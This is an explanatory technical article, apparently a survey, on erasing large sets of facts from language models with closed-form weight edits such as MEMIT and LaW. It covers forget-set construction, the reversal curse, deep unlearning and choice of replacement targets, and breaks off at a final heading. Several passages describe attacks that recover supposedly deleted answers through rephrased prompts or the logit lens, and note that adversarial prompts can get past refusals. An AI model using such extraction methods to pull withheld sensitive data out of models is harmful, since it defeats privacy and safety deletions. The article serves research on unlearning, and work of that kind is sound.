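# Erasing thousands of facts from a language model with mass-editing and closed-form weight updates

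## What it means to erase a fact from a model's weights

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. After training on a very large body of text, it can complete "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle", although nobody entered that fact by hand. What the model has learned about Seattle is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusted. Mass-editing methods change many such facts at once by solving an equation for new values of a few weight matrices. This is a closed-form update, which requires no further step-by-step training of the weights. Researchers developed these methods to insert facts, but the same calculation can also remove them, thousands at a time.

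The demand for bulk deletion comes partly from law. Privacy rules can oblige a developer to remove a person's data on request, and publishers object to models that have memorised their text (The New York Times has sued OpenAI over its articles). The other motive is safety. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) argue that a model that can describe how to make a bioweapon but refuses to is still a problem, because adversarial prompts can get past the refusal and anyone who has the weights can search them directly.

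In *Large Scale Knowledge Washing* (2024, presented at the ICLR 2025 machine-learning conference), Wang, Wu and colleagues introduced the term "knowledge washing" for removing a very large set of facts from a model while disturbing its ability to reason as little as possible. They write each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (James Gobbo, residence, Toorak), and turn the triple into a sentence, "James Gobbo resides in Toorak". The list of facts to erase is the forget set. Their largest dataset holds 332,036 facts, but they washed only the known facts, those the model answered correctly beforehand, which numbered 26,896 in the smaller of their two models and 40,182 in the larger. After washing, the model should respond to the prompt "James Gobbo resides in" with a random answer or none, while still solving problems that need no stored facts.

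### The MLP layer as a memory

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. For every token the model carries a vector, the hidden state, and each layer adds two things to it. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP part (for multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward part) transforms the vector of each token on its own. In the arrangement that GPT-J uses, a 6-billion-parameter model common in this research, layer l computes

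hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ, with mˡ = W_out σ(W_in γ(hˡ⁻¹)).

Here aˡ is the attention contribution and mˡ the MLP contribution. The function γ rescales the hidden state, W_in expands it into a vector typically four times as long, σ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry, and W_out shrinks the result back to the original length. Mass-editing changes only W_out. For a given text, the input to W_out is called the key and the output is called the value.

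The terms "key" and "value" come from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* by Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020). They noted that MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters and that hardly anyone had studied what these layers do. In their slightly different usage, a key is one row of the first matrix, which responds to a pattern in the text, and a value is the matching row of the second, which pushes the model towards certain next words. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and had graduate students look at the 25 text fragments that activated each key most. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key, such as fragments ending in a time range or fragments about television shows.

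The same study gives reasons to doubt that one could find the row for Toorak and blank it, because a layer's prediction combines many memories. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 memories in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual memory in it.

The editing methods therefore treat W_out as a whole, as what engineers call a linear associative memory. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, took this view from work on neural memories of the 1970s. Put all the keys that a layer has stored side by side as the columns of a matrix K, and the corresponding values as the columns of V. A good memory is a matrix W for which WK comes as close as possible to V. The one with the smallest squared error is

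W₀ = VKᵀ(KKᵀ)⁻¹.

VKᵀ is the sum of the products of each stored value with its key. If the keys were unit vectors at right angles to one another and filled the whole space, multiplying this sum by a key would return exactly that key's value. But real keys overlap; the key for one Australian politician probably resembles the key for another, so the sum alone would return a mixture of their values. Multiplying by the inverse of KKᵀ corrects for the overlap as well as any single matrix can.

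The matrix KKᵀ is called the key covariance, though strictly it is proportional to the covariance of the keys without subtracting their mean. It matters more than its place in the formula suggests because it represents everything an update should leave alone. K itself can't be written down because, as *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) restates, pretraining is opaque and the stored keys are not accessible. However, KKᵀ can be estimated by running ordinary text through the model and recording the vectors that enter W_out. Wang and colleagues cite a sample of 100,000 WikiText examples for this estimate.

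This is a fairly bold idealisation. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma et al., 2022), which introduced the mass-editing method MEMIT, assumes that pretraining has brought W_out to the least-squares optimum, W₀. But pretraining minimises the error of the whole network's next-token predictions, which doesn't guarantee that any one matrix ends up at W₀. The best argument for the assumption is that the edits work in practice. Even if the assumption holds exactly, it makes deletion awkward, because every fact in the layer shares the same numbers and removing one means recomputing a matrix that also encodes all the others.

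### How causal tracing picked the layers

GPT-J has 28 layers, each with its own W_out, and an editor has to choose among them. Meng, Bau and colleagues chose using a procedure they call causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle", and the researchers save all its hidden states. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens, which obscures the subject and lowers the probability of "Seattle". In the last run, they keep the noise but restore one saved hidden state, at a single token and layer. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that state carried information about the fact.

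In a test of 1,000 factual statements on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, adding noise cut the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of that recovery came from MLP layers. Restoring their contributions alone recovered up to 6.6 points at that token, compared with 1.6 for attention.

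Meng and colleagues inferred from this that when the model processes the last token of a name, MLP layers in the middle of the stack look up properties of the subject, and attention in higher layers copies the result to the position where the model produces the answer. Their editing method, ROME, rewrites the value for one key in one of these MLP layers. In their tests, it worked best in middle layers at the subject's last token, the same location that tracing had identified. MEMIT extends the method to many facts and a range of layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). This approach is called locate-then-edit.

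ROME edits an association in only one direction. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits, so a forget set that lists a fact in one direction may leave the reverse in the model.

### Does it matter where the fact is?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the link between tracing and editing for individual facts, whereas earlier work had compared averages. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, then used ROME to plant a false answer for each at various layers. They measured success with the rewrite score, which is the increase in the false answer's probability divided by the largest possible increase.

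Edits did not go better at layers with strong traces, so locating a fact did not help an editor choose where to intervene. The correlation between trace strength and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most layers. In a regression, the choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised that to only 94.8%. Many facts appeared to sit in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, but the edits still worked.

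The regression figures are somewhat weaker evidence than they look, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got the same result when they scored the edits on paraphrases and on neighbouring subjects, and when they used a second dataset or GPT-2 XL. They also tested erasure directly by lowering the probability of "Spain" after "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". Across all task variants and four editing methods, including MEMIT, tracing added at most 3.2% to the variance explained.

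So there is no support for choosing which layer to edit by tracing the fact, or for concluding from a successful edit that the fact was stored in that layer. Causal tracing may still correctly describe where information travels during a forward pass, and it did help identify the subject's last token as the place to intervene. The least-squares formula can be applied to any layer, and editing early-to-middle MLP layers is still sensible because it scores well. The experiments covered only short English prompts and two models of at most 6 billion parameters, so the finding may not carry over to much larger models.

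For deletion, the more troubling part is the explanation Hase and colleagues suggest, which is that information builds up across layers and an edit at one layer can apparently override what five or ten others contribute. That is enough to insert a fact but not to delete one, because the original may still be stored in the other layers. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) starts from a similar concern. It hypothesizes that robust edits should target the MLP layers that look a fact up rather than the later components that extract it for the answer, since an adversary could find another way to extract whatever remains in the hidden states.

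Testing such ideas requires knowing where a fact is stored, and nobody knows this for a naturally trained model. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, solved this problem by planting facts in known locations. They continued the training of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on personal details of 1,200 invented people, split into six groups, and restricted each group's training to its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Then they applied existing unlearning methods and measured whether the weights that changed were the ones that held the data, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515. AlphaEdit, a descendant of MEMIT, did no better. A deliberately simple method that was given the true locations scored 0.915, and it also leaked the fewest addresses when the researchers later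 fine-tuned the models on other people's details.

That seems to contradict Hase and colleagues, but they tested whether a new answer comes out, while Boglioni and colleagues' leak test checked whether the old one comes back. Location can matter for keeping the old answer from returning even if it doesn't matter for producing a new one. The localization dispute is mostly about editing, and its result does not transfer to erasure without more evidence. LACUNA also calls for caution, because its facts sit in weights scattered at random over most of the network, whereas AlphaEdit can change only W_out in a few layers, and natural training may not store facts in anything like that pattern. The informed method's advantage was also not uniform. For numerical details such as phone numbers, one of the ordinary methods resisted the leak test equally well.

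### Three standards of erasure

Take James Gobbo again. Someone who claims to have erased his residence from a model could mean any of the following.

1. The output standard: the model no longer produces "Toorak" when a prompt asks where Gobbo lives.

2. The internal standard: no test on the model's hidden states or weights recovers "Toorak" either.

3. The retraining standard: the model behaves as it would if its training text had never mentioned where Gobbo lives.

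Most published evidence concerns the output standard. Wang and colleagues let the washed model generate ten tokens after the prompt and count the fact as still present if the right answer appears among them. A low count supports the claim that the model has stopped giving the answer to prompts of that kind, but not to prompts worded differently. A model that answers "Toorak" to a rephrased question fails even the output standard. Patil and colleagues edited facts out of models, then asked the questions in automatically rephrased forms, and recovered the "deleted" answer within 20 candidates 29% of the time.

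Testing a model against the internal standard requires access to its internals. Patil and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts intermediate hidden states into ranked lists of words, and found the deleted answer among 20 candidates 38% of the time, including in models that assigned it zero output probability after editing. One successful extraction is enough to refute a claim of internal erasure, but a failed attack doesn't prove the claim, because a different attack might succeed. Patil and colleagues built a defence that cut the success rate of their hidden-state attack from 38% to 2.4%, but it did worse against attacks they hadn't designed it for.

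The retraining standard compares the edited model with a second model trained from scratch on the same text minus the passages about Gobbo's home. Almost nobody can afford to retrain a large model this way, which is why unlearning exists as a field. Planting facts in a model is a partial substitute for retraining. Boglioni and colleagues kept the weights from before the planting, so they could check whether an unlearning method had moved individual weights back toward their earlier values.

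A model can meet the retraining standard and still fail the output standard, so the retraining standard is not simply the strictest. For example, a model trained without any text saying where Gobbo lived might still produce "Toorak" based on other text about him. A model that produces nothing after "James Gobbo resides in" passes the output standard, but it behaves differently from a model trained without the fact, which would produce some plausible place. It is unclear which behaviour a regulator would want. Patil and colleagues observe that "deleting" data has a settled meaning for databases but not for language models.

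The studies also differ in scale. Wang and colleagues set out to erase tens of thousands of facts and judged the result by what the model generated. Patil and colleagues examined the model's internals, but they deleted one fact at a time and found it hard to delete even a single fact completely.

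## Turning the knowledge to be removed into a list of facts

Deletion requests are usually vague, such as "everything the model knows about James Gobbo". A closed-form update needs keys, and each key comes from a particular piece of text, so the knowledge has to be written as a list of prompts. Anything missing from the list is treated as part of the knowledge that the key covariance represents, which the update is designed to preserve.

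### From Wikipedia to a forget set

Wang and colleagues used three lists of facts, and they built the largest, Wiki-Latest, themselves. They extracted about 16 million triples from a recent Wikipedia dump and had gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, rewrite triples as sentences containing both the subject and the answer. They processed only 1 million of the triples, and about a third of those yielded valid facts, 332,036 in total.

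The next step is to cut each sentence just before the answer. "ChatGPT is developed by OpenAI" becomes the prompt "ChatGPT is developed by" and the answer "OpenAI". The prompt supplies the key, and the answer is used to check whether the model can complete the sentence. The answer must come last because a GPT-style model reads from left to right. "Toorak is where James Gobbo lives" states the same fact as "James Gobbo resides in Toorak", but it starts with the answer, which leaves no text for the prompt.

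The rewriting model determines the wording of each fact, and every later step uses that wording. One Wiki-Latest prompt is "Yago Fernando da Silva speaks and writes", and its recorded answer is "in Portuguese". If the matching rule is read strictly, a model that continued with "Portuguese" alone would get no credit for the fact.

The other two lists are older. zsRE is a question-answering dataset with 19,086 facts. Meng and colleagues made CounterFact to test whether an editing method can plant false answers, so a deletion can use only its true answers. It has 21,929 records, or 20,877 after conflicting ones are removed.

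### Which facts does the model know?

Wang and colleagues ran their ten-token test before the washing as well as after it, and treated the facts that passed as known.

| Dataset | Facts listed | Known to GPT-2 XL | Known to GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 19,086 | 1,212 (6%) | 1,951 (10%) |
| CounterFact | 20,877 | 3,680 (18%) | 5,702 (27%) |
| Wiki-Latest | 332,036 | 26,896 (8%) | 40,182 (12%) |

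Since the washing covers only facts the model knows, a "332,036-fact" deletion targets about 27,000 facts in one model and 40,000 in the other, each roughly a tenth of the stated total. The filter is sensible, since there is no point in changing the weights to remove an answer the model doesn't give. It also fixes the starting accuracy at 100%, which makes the forgetting scores easy to read.

The filter makes the list specific to one model, however. GPT-J has four times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL and contained about one and a half times as many of the facts on every list. A current model would presumably contain even more, so the same 332,036 sentences could yield many more facts to delete.

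A bigger worry is that failing one prompt doesn't show that the model lacks the fact. Before any washing, Wang and colleagues also gave the models rephrased versions of the zsRE and CounterFact prompts. GPT-2 XL answered 68% of the rephrased zsRE prompts and 46% of the rephrased CounterFact prompts, and GPT-J answered 70% and 51%. Both models had scored 100% on the original wording of these facts, so rewording alone lost roughly a third to a half of the answers. Some facts marked "unknown" should likewise surface under a wording that nobody tried, and those facts never enter the forget set.

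*Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) cites related evidence from multiple-choice questions, where models that failed to produce an answer on their own could still pick it out when the prompt contained it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) argues more generally that unlearning methods often assume the model has firmly learned the listed facts, when its knowledge may be partial or uncertain.

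Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, use a filter that accounts for both points. They turn each triple into a multiple-choice question with four answers and an "Unknown" option, and keep the fact only if the model chooses correctly with enough confidence. Before filtering, they rescale the model's probabilities to match how often it is right. On Qwen3.5-27B, an open 27-billion-parameter model from 2026, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.144 to 0.062.

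For a privacy deletion, a lenient filter seems the better choice. Omitting an entry leaves the personal detail in the model, which is worse than the slight disturbance to the weights from an unnecessary entry.

### Other names and other right answers

When Wang, Niu and colleagues extracted facts from the Harry Potter novels, they had to merge different names for the same character, such as Lily Evans and Lily Potter. They also merged overlapping relations, so that "sibling of" and "sister of" between the same two characters became one entry.

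Merging an entity's different names is right for counting what a model knows, but in a forget set the names should stay separate. MEMIT takes its key from the last token of the subject's name, and "Lily Evans" and "Lily Potter" end in different tokens, so an update computed for one name may not carry over to the other. It is safer to collect all of an entity's names and write every fact about it under each one, though this multiplies the length of the list.

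Relations with several right answers cause a different problem. For example, many products correctly complete "Apple developed", including the iPhone. If the list records "iPhone" and the model continues with "the Macintosh", the ten-token test marks the iPhone fact as unknown and the deletion skips it.

MEMIT doesn't allow a batch to contain two triples with the same subject and relation but different objects. That rule makes sense for insertion, where one prompt can't have two new answers, but deletion doesn't need it if every fact gets the same replacement. Even then, the prompt "Apple developed" yields the same key whichever product the triple names, so the update can't target the fact about the iPhone without also affecting the one about the Macintosh. In effect, the update deletes the pair of subject and relation, although the list is written in triples.

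### The same fact from the other side

ROME's edits work in only one direction, which is an example of a general weakness of language models called the reversal curse. Training a model on "A is B" often doesn't enable it to answer questions about B with A.

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, measured the reversal curse in edited models. They planted false facts, such as that Paris is the capital of England, and then asked for the capital of England. They kept only cases where the unedited model gave the original answer, here London. On Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, MEMIT's edits produced the planted answer 97.72% of the time when the question was in the same direction as the edit, and 0.19% of the time when it was reversed. AlphaEdit scored 98.45% and 0.88%. The edited models did better on reversed yes-or-no questions ("Is the capital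 of England Paris?"), but gave the desired answer only about 30% of the time.

These experiments tested insertion. Xu and colleagues didn't run the corresponding test for deletion, which would check whether the model still names Paris as the capital of France. They did find that an edit hardly changed the probability of the original answer to the reversed question (London), so a forward deletion probably leaves the reversed answer nearly unchanged too.

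One method did much better, with 51.78% on the reversed questions, but it puts the new fact and some examples into the prompt and changes no weights, so it can't be used for deletion. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proposes constructing keys from both sides of a statement and installing them together in diffusion language models. These models can fill in missing words anywhere in a text, so they don't depend on reading order in the same way.

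For an ordinary model, the obvious remedy is to list each fact twice, once with each entity as the subject. Triples derived from Wikipedia often include only one version. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) considered the source of triples that Wang and colleagues used for Wiki-Latest. They found cases where it recorded that country A borders country B but not that B borders A, and they created synthetic data instead.

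The reversed entry can also cause harm. It works well for capitals, where the prompt has one right answer in either direction. But "The residents of Toorak include" has thousands of right answers, and washing that prompt to protect Gobbo would affect all of them.

### Facts that follow from other facts

Suppose a model no longer says that Camila Flores has a child named Wyatt Ross. If it still says that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross, anyone can put the deleted fact back together. (Strictly this is a guess, since Wyatt could have a different mother, but a privacy breach doesn't need certainty.)

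Wu and colleagues call a deletion "deep" if the target fact no longer follows from the remaining facts under a given set of rules. They created EDU-RELAT to test for this. The dataset contains 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 fictitious people, along with 48 rules of inference. They trained four models on it, then tried to delete 55 of the family facts, one at a time.

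There is usually more than one way to make a fact underivable. In the example, removing either Wyatt's father or Camila's husband would break that particular inference. Wu and colleagues therefore looked for minimal sets, meaning sets of facts whose removal blocks every derivation of the target and from which no fact can be left out. More than half of the facts in the dataset had between 6 and 17 different minimal sets by their search, and a single set could contain more than ten facts. They scored each deletion by two numbers:

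- Recall is the share of a minimal set that the model has forgotten, using whichever set gives the best score.
- Accuracy is the share of all other facts that the model still answers correctly.

No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy with any of the four models. Among results with a recall of at least 0.8, the highest accuracy was 0.77, from gradient ascent (training the model to do worse on the target) on Llama 2 7B. So deleting one fact thoroughly also removed nearly a quarter of the others. The damage was mainly to facts about other family relationships, and less to facts about jobs and birthplaces. When the aim was only to stop the model from stating the target fact, gradient ascent did so without a significant loss of other facts.

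None of the four methods was an editing method like MEMIT, so the figures don't apply directly to editing. I suspect editing methods won't do much better, because an editor that protects neighbouring facts will also protect the ones from which a reader can infer the target.

Wang, Niu and colleagues repeated the exercise on larger and newer models, using facts from the Harry Potter novels that the models had learned in ordinary training. They chose the 100 known facts with the most supporting chains of inference. Qwen3.5-27B had about 32 such chains per fact. Their score ranges from 0 (the chains are as strong as before) to 1 (every chain is broken).

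With gradient ascent on Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, deleting only the 100 targets gave a score of 0.55. Deleting all the supporting facts found by a search raised the score to 1.00, but the model got every question about nearby facts wrong and scored zero on a reasoning test. Wang, Niu and colleagues' method, which picks a minimal set of supporting facts that breaks every chain found, scored 0.69 and preserved 90% of the model's answers about nearby facts.

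This doesn't yet scale to mass deletion. Averaged over five training methods on Qwen3.5-27B, the score fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200. The search for supporting chains took 80 seconds per target, so searching one at a time for a list as long as GPT-J's 40,182 known facts would take about 37 days. A mass deletion might get some of the benefit without the search if its list covers a subject so completely that it already includes the supporting facts. Wiki-Latest probably isn't that complete, since it draws on one in sixteen of the available triples.

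### Everything about one person

Listing every fact about a subject can cause a problem, because *MEMIT-Merge* (Dong, Shen and Xia, 2025) found that MEMIT works badly when many facts in a batch share a subject. MEMIT takes each fact's key at the end of the subject's name. In "John Smith's father is" and "John Smith's employer is", the words up to that point are identical, and a model that reads from left to right hasn't yet seen the rest. Both facts therefore have the same key, but they need different values.

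A matrix can return only one output for one input. If n facts share the key k and have target values v₁ to vₙ with average v̄, their squared error is

Σᵢ‖Wk − vᵢ‖² = n‖Wk − v̄‖² + Σᵢ‖vᵢ − v̄‖².

The last sum doesn't depend on W, so the update pulls the output towards the average of the targets. If the targets are "Bob" and "a bank in Leeds", their average may not produce either answer.

Dong and colleagues tested this with 100 facts whose subject was John Smith, and with the same relations and objects assigned to 100 different people. In four models, MEMIT succeeded on 99% to 100% of the edits when the subjects were different people and 27% to 38% when they were all John Smith. Success on the John Smith facts began to decline at a batch of two edits and fell below 50% at ten.

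Their remedy, MEMIT-Merge, computes one value for all the facts about a subject, chosen to make all the new answers together as probable as possible. It raised the success rate on the 100 John Smith facts to between 51% and 71%. The abstract's figure of more than 90% can't refer to batches of this size.

A privacy request is almost always a batch of this kind, since it covers one person's address, employer, relatives and date of birth. But deletion may be easier than the insertions that Dong and colleagues tested. If every fact gets the same replacement target, such as the marker that ends a text, all the values have to produce the same output. They should therefore lie closer together, and a single merged value could plausibly work for every fact. None of the work discussed here shows this experimentally.

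A value that makes the model stop after "John Smith", whatever the question, also affects the facts one wanted to keep. It would become harder to erase a politician's home address without erasing the offices he held.

Rewording the facts in the list can also reduce the conflict. When Dong and colleagues put the relation first ("The name of the father of John Smith is"), the average distance between keys for different facts about the same person rose to 10.5, compared with about 26 between keys for different people. In their tests, edits succeeded more often as this distance grew. Wang and colleagues' washing method instead takes its keys from the last token of the prompt, after the relation has entered the hidden state. But its calculation starts from a MEMIT update, which may bring the conflict back in.

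### Passages and procedures

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their work is limited to triples and expect washing from plain text to be harder. One option is to extract triples from the text, as Wang, Niu and colleagues did for the Harry Potter novels. They used GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to list the characters, extract the relations between them chapter by chapter and check for omissions.

Triples suit a novel's family trees. They don't help a publisher who objects that a model reproduces its articles word for word, because the triples don't contain the wording. They also suit procedures poorly, because a recipe or a piece of code depends on the order of its steps, and separate triples lose that order.

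Editing methods have begun to move beyond triples. *Everything is Editable* (2024) introduced UnKEBench, a benchmark for editing free text, and a method that trains a whole layer. In *AnyEdit*, Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025) kept the least-squares update and studied why it fails on long answers. MEMIT changes the hidden state at a single token, and that change has less influence as the answer gets longer. In their tests, MEMIT and AlphaEdit performed much worse once the target text exceeded 30 tokens.

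AnyEdit splits the target text Y into chunks Y₁ to Yₖ and edits one token for each. At every step it feeds the model the question X and the chunks so far, then looks for the change to the hidden state that maximises

P(Yⱼ | X, Y₁, …, Yⱼ₋₁).

A least-squares update then writes these changes into the weights. On UnKEBench with Llama 3 8B, Jiang and colleagues scored from 0 to 100 how closely the output matched the target text. The unedited model scored 24, MEMIT 30 and AnyEdit 93. Adding the procedure to MEMIT increased the time per edit from about 16 to 21 seconds.

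AnyEdit inserts text, and its experiments edited one item at a time, so it is not yet a tool for mass deletion, but its chunking could be reused. Erasing only the opening of a memorised article would stop the model from reciting it from the start, but someone who supplied the first half might still get the second. To cover these later starting points, the forget set could include an entry for each chunk, with all the preceding text as the prompt and the chunk as the answer. A single article would then need many entries, and the list would still not cover a procedure that the model can explain in other words.

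## Choosing what the model should say instead

MEMIT takes a list of triples, each ending with the new answer. To change where James Gobbo lives, an editor would enter something like (James Gobbo, residence, Geelong). A deletion request specifies only the answer to remove, so the editor must either invent a replacement or change the method to work without one.

### The options

Let x be the prompt "James Gobbo resides in", y the true answer "Toorak", and p(w) the probability that the edited model assigns to the continuation w after x. The last column of the table gives the intended result of each objective, which the edited model does not always produce.

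| Replacement target | Objective | Intended continuation of x |
|---|---|---|
| End-of-text token | maximise p(end of text) | nothing, the output stops |
| Refusal | maximise p("I don't know") | "I don't know" |
| Meaningless word | maximise p("dummy") | "dummy" |
| False answer | maximise p("Geelong") | "Geelong" |
| Less of the true answer | minimise p(y) | anything but "Toorak" |
| Maximum uncertainty | maximise the entropy of p | an arbitrary token |
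| No target | maximise the change in the edited matrix's output | unpredictable |

The end-of-text token separates documents in the training data, and generation stops when the model produces it. Wang and colleagues used this token as the target when they deleted facts with MEMIT. In one of their sample outputs, the edited model stopped at once, as intended, when asked which fictional universe a character belongs to. But it still answered "Norway" to a prompt for which that answer had supposedly been erased, and it completed "Yago Fernando da Silva speaks and writes" with "English".

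Patil and colleagues tried the next four targets in the table. They used "dummy" in their main experiments because it worked better than "I don't know", which also reads oddly at the end of an unfinished sentence. They included false answers only for comparison, since wrong answers to sensitive questions are undesirable.

Minimising p(y) doesn't determine where the lost probability goes. Presumably most of it goes to answers that were already likely, and these may be close to the truth. If the erased answer is "Toorak", a suburb of Melbourne, a model that switches to "Melbourne" meets the objective but still reveals the city.

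Maximum uncertainty avoids this by flattening the whole distribution. Its objective is the entropy

H = −Σ_w p(w) log p(w),

which is highest when every token is equally likely. Patil and colleagues averaged this quantity over the logit-lens distributions at several layers, in order to hide the answer from someone reading the hidden states as well. They also designed a narrower objective that minimises

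max(0, p(y) − p₍ₖ₎ + m)

at each chosen layer, where p₍ₖ₎ is the probability of the k-th most likely token and m is a safety margin. Once "Toorak" has dropped far enough below the top k, this term is zero and asks for no further change. How often an attacker can recover the answer varies widely with the choice of objective.

The last row is LaW (Large Scale Washing), which Wang and colleagues developed for deletion. It looks for a weight change Δ that maximizes ‖ΔK_w‖², where K_w holds the keys of the facts to be erased, while limiting the disturbance to ordinary text. This pushes the output for Gobbo's key away from its current value without specifying a new one.

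### Turning a word into a vector

The least-squares equation works with vectors, so someone has to translate a target such as "dummy" into the value that W_out should return. Meng and colleagues do this by gradient descent, separately for each fact. They run the model on the prompt and add a vector δ to the hidden state h at the last token of the subject's name, in the highest of the layers to be edited (layer 8 in GPT-J). Then they adjust δ to make the target o more likely:

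δ = argmin (1/P) Σⱼ −log p(o after xⱼ + prompt).

The xⱼ are P random pieces of text placed in front of the prompt, so that the vector works in more than one context. The model's weights stay fixed during this search. For GPT-J, the search takes 25 steps, and Meng and colleagues cap the length of δ at three-quarters of the length of h. The resulting hidden state, z = h + δ, is the target for the weight update.

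Although the weight update is closed-form, computing the vectors requires a small training loop, which takes up most of the running time. For 10,000 facts on GPT-J, computing the vectors took 6.54 hours and everything else took 0.90 hours, most of it for inverting a large matrix. At that rate, the vectors for GPT-J's 40,182 known facts in Wiki-Latest would take about 26 hours if computed one after another, but they don't depend on each other, so several machines could share the work.

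The choice of target determines what gradient descent optimises. To lower p(y) or raise the entropy instead, an editor changes that objective and leaves the least-squares step as it is, so Patil and colleagues could combine each of their objectives with both ROME and MEMIT. Even if every fact has the same target, gradient descent must still run separately for each one, because each starts from a different hidden state. LaW's objective has no target, but LaW still depends on this gradient descent. Its search starts from a MEMIT edit towards the end-of-text token because starting from random values worked badly.

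### Short targets and long ones

Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, compared three kinds of target on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. One question asks for a popular book by the invented Hsiao Yun-Hwa. The targets were:

- the word "dummy";
- a false answer in a full sentence, which names a cookery book called "Culinary Delights: The Spice of Life";
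- an "avoidant" answer written by GPT-4, which disclaims any information about her books and offers *Pride and Prejudice* as a well-known book by someone else.

Llama 2 7B was edited on a tenth of the benchmark's questions and compared with the retraining standard, a model never trained on those questions. With "dummy" as the target, ROME passed the forgetting test because a statistical comparison found no significant difference between the two models (p = 0.12, against a threshold of 0.05).

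But the edit had badly damaged the model. On questions about authors it was supposed to remember, the overlap between its answers and the correct ones was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.98 for the model trained without the deleted facts. With the two longer targets, ROME did even worse, and the edited models gave no output for many questions. Adjusting the learning rate and the cap on δ didn't help.

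ROME makes one edit at a time and the damage adds up, so these results probably exaggerate the damage MEMIT would do with the same targets. The difference between short and long targets is still informative, and it fits with Patil and colleagues' preference for "dummy" and with MEMIT's poor results on long answers in Jiang and colleagues' tests. A short target is the safer choice for a method that edits only one token per fact.

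### Does a replacement use up capacity?

Wang and colleagues have a more basic objection to replacement targets. They argue that a model has finite capacity, and that redirecting every fact to the end-of-text token writes thousands of new facts into it, which may disturb its existing abilities. Removing knowledge should therefore do less harm than replacing it. They present this argument as an intuition rather than a proven result.

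Taken literally, the argument fails for a matrix. W_out returns a vector for every key, so it has no slots that a deletion could empty. Any successful deletion changes the vector returned for Gobbo's key, and so writes a new association of some kind. This is true whether a model that used to answer "Norway" now answers "Denmark" or stops instead.

A weaker version seems more reasonable. Insertion requires one particular output for each key, while deletion can accept any output that doesn't lead to "Toorak", so deletion could allow a gentler update. But LaW seeks the largest change to the output within its limit, even though the smallest change that removes the answer would be enough. In the main experiments, that limit lets LaW disturb ordinary text 10% more than the MEMIT edit it starts from.

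If replacement targets used up capacity, LaW should preserve reasoning better than MEMIT. When Wang and colleagues erased Wiki-Latest facts from GPT-2 XL, average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 51.1% to 50.3% with MEMIT and to 48.3% with LaW. The comparison isn't quite fair to LaW, which erased more, leaving 19% of the known facts compared with MEMIT's 30%. Still, the results give no sign that LaW saved capacity.

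The argument's count of new associations is also misleading. Teaching the model to answer 26,896 prompts with the same marker is more repetitive than teaching it 26,896 unrelated answers, and may well be easier.

### Refusing or making something up

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Editing as Unlearning*, defend replacement targets. They treat deletion as an edit to an "empty" answer and argue that, for a language model, the empty answer is a refusal. On this view, "I don't know" is the honest response from a model that never learned the fact, because developers usually tune chat models to answer unfamiliar questions that way.

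That argument makes sense for chat models, but GPT-J and GPT-2 XL only continue text. For them, a plausible wrong answer comes closer to the retraining standard than a refusal does. LaW sometimes produces one. In Wang and colleagues' samples, the washed model answered "Denmark" where the truth was Norway, which resembles what an ordinary model would write if it had never learned the fact. Two other answers do not. The model answered "None" to the question about the fictional universe and gave "iban chat" for the languages of Yago Fernando da Silva.

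A user can't tell "Denmark" from a real answer. Wang and colleagues accept that a washed model may complete "ChatGPT is developed by" with another company's name, and that this raises concerns about hallucination, in which a model confidently states something false. They reply that instruction tuning, further training on example questions and answers, could later teach the model to say "I don't know" when it lacks a fact.

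They didn't test this, and it may be harder than it sounds. The tuning would have to make the model refuse on erased facts but not on facts it still has, and a fluent answer like "Denmark" gives little sign that a fact is missing. More training could also bring back some of the erased facts. In the meantime, a person who asked for an address to be removed might find the model giving a wrong one.

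Refusals can mislead too. If the edit makes the model answer the prompt with "I don't know" while "Toorak" remains readable in the hidden states, the refusal misrepresents what the model contains. The edit would then have the weakness that Patil and colleagues criticised in models trained to withhold dangerous information.

A short refusal still looks like the best default for a chat model, because the user learns that no answer is available and isn't given an invented one. The end-of-text token is probably the nearest equivalent for a model that only continues text.

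### Letting the model write its own refusals

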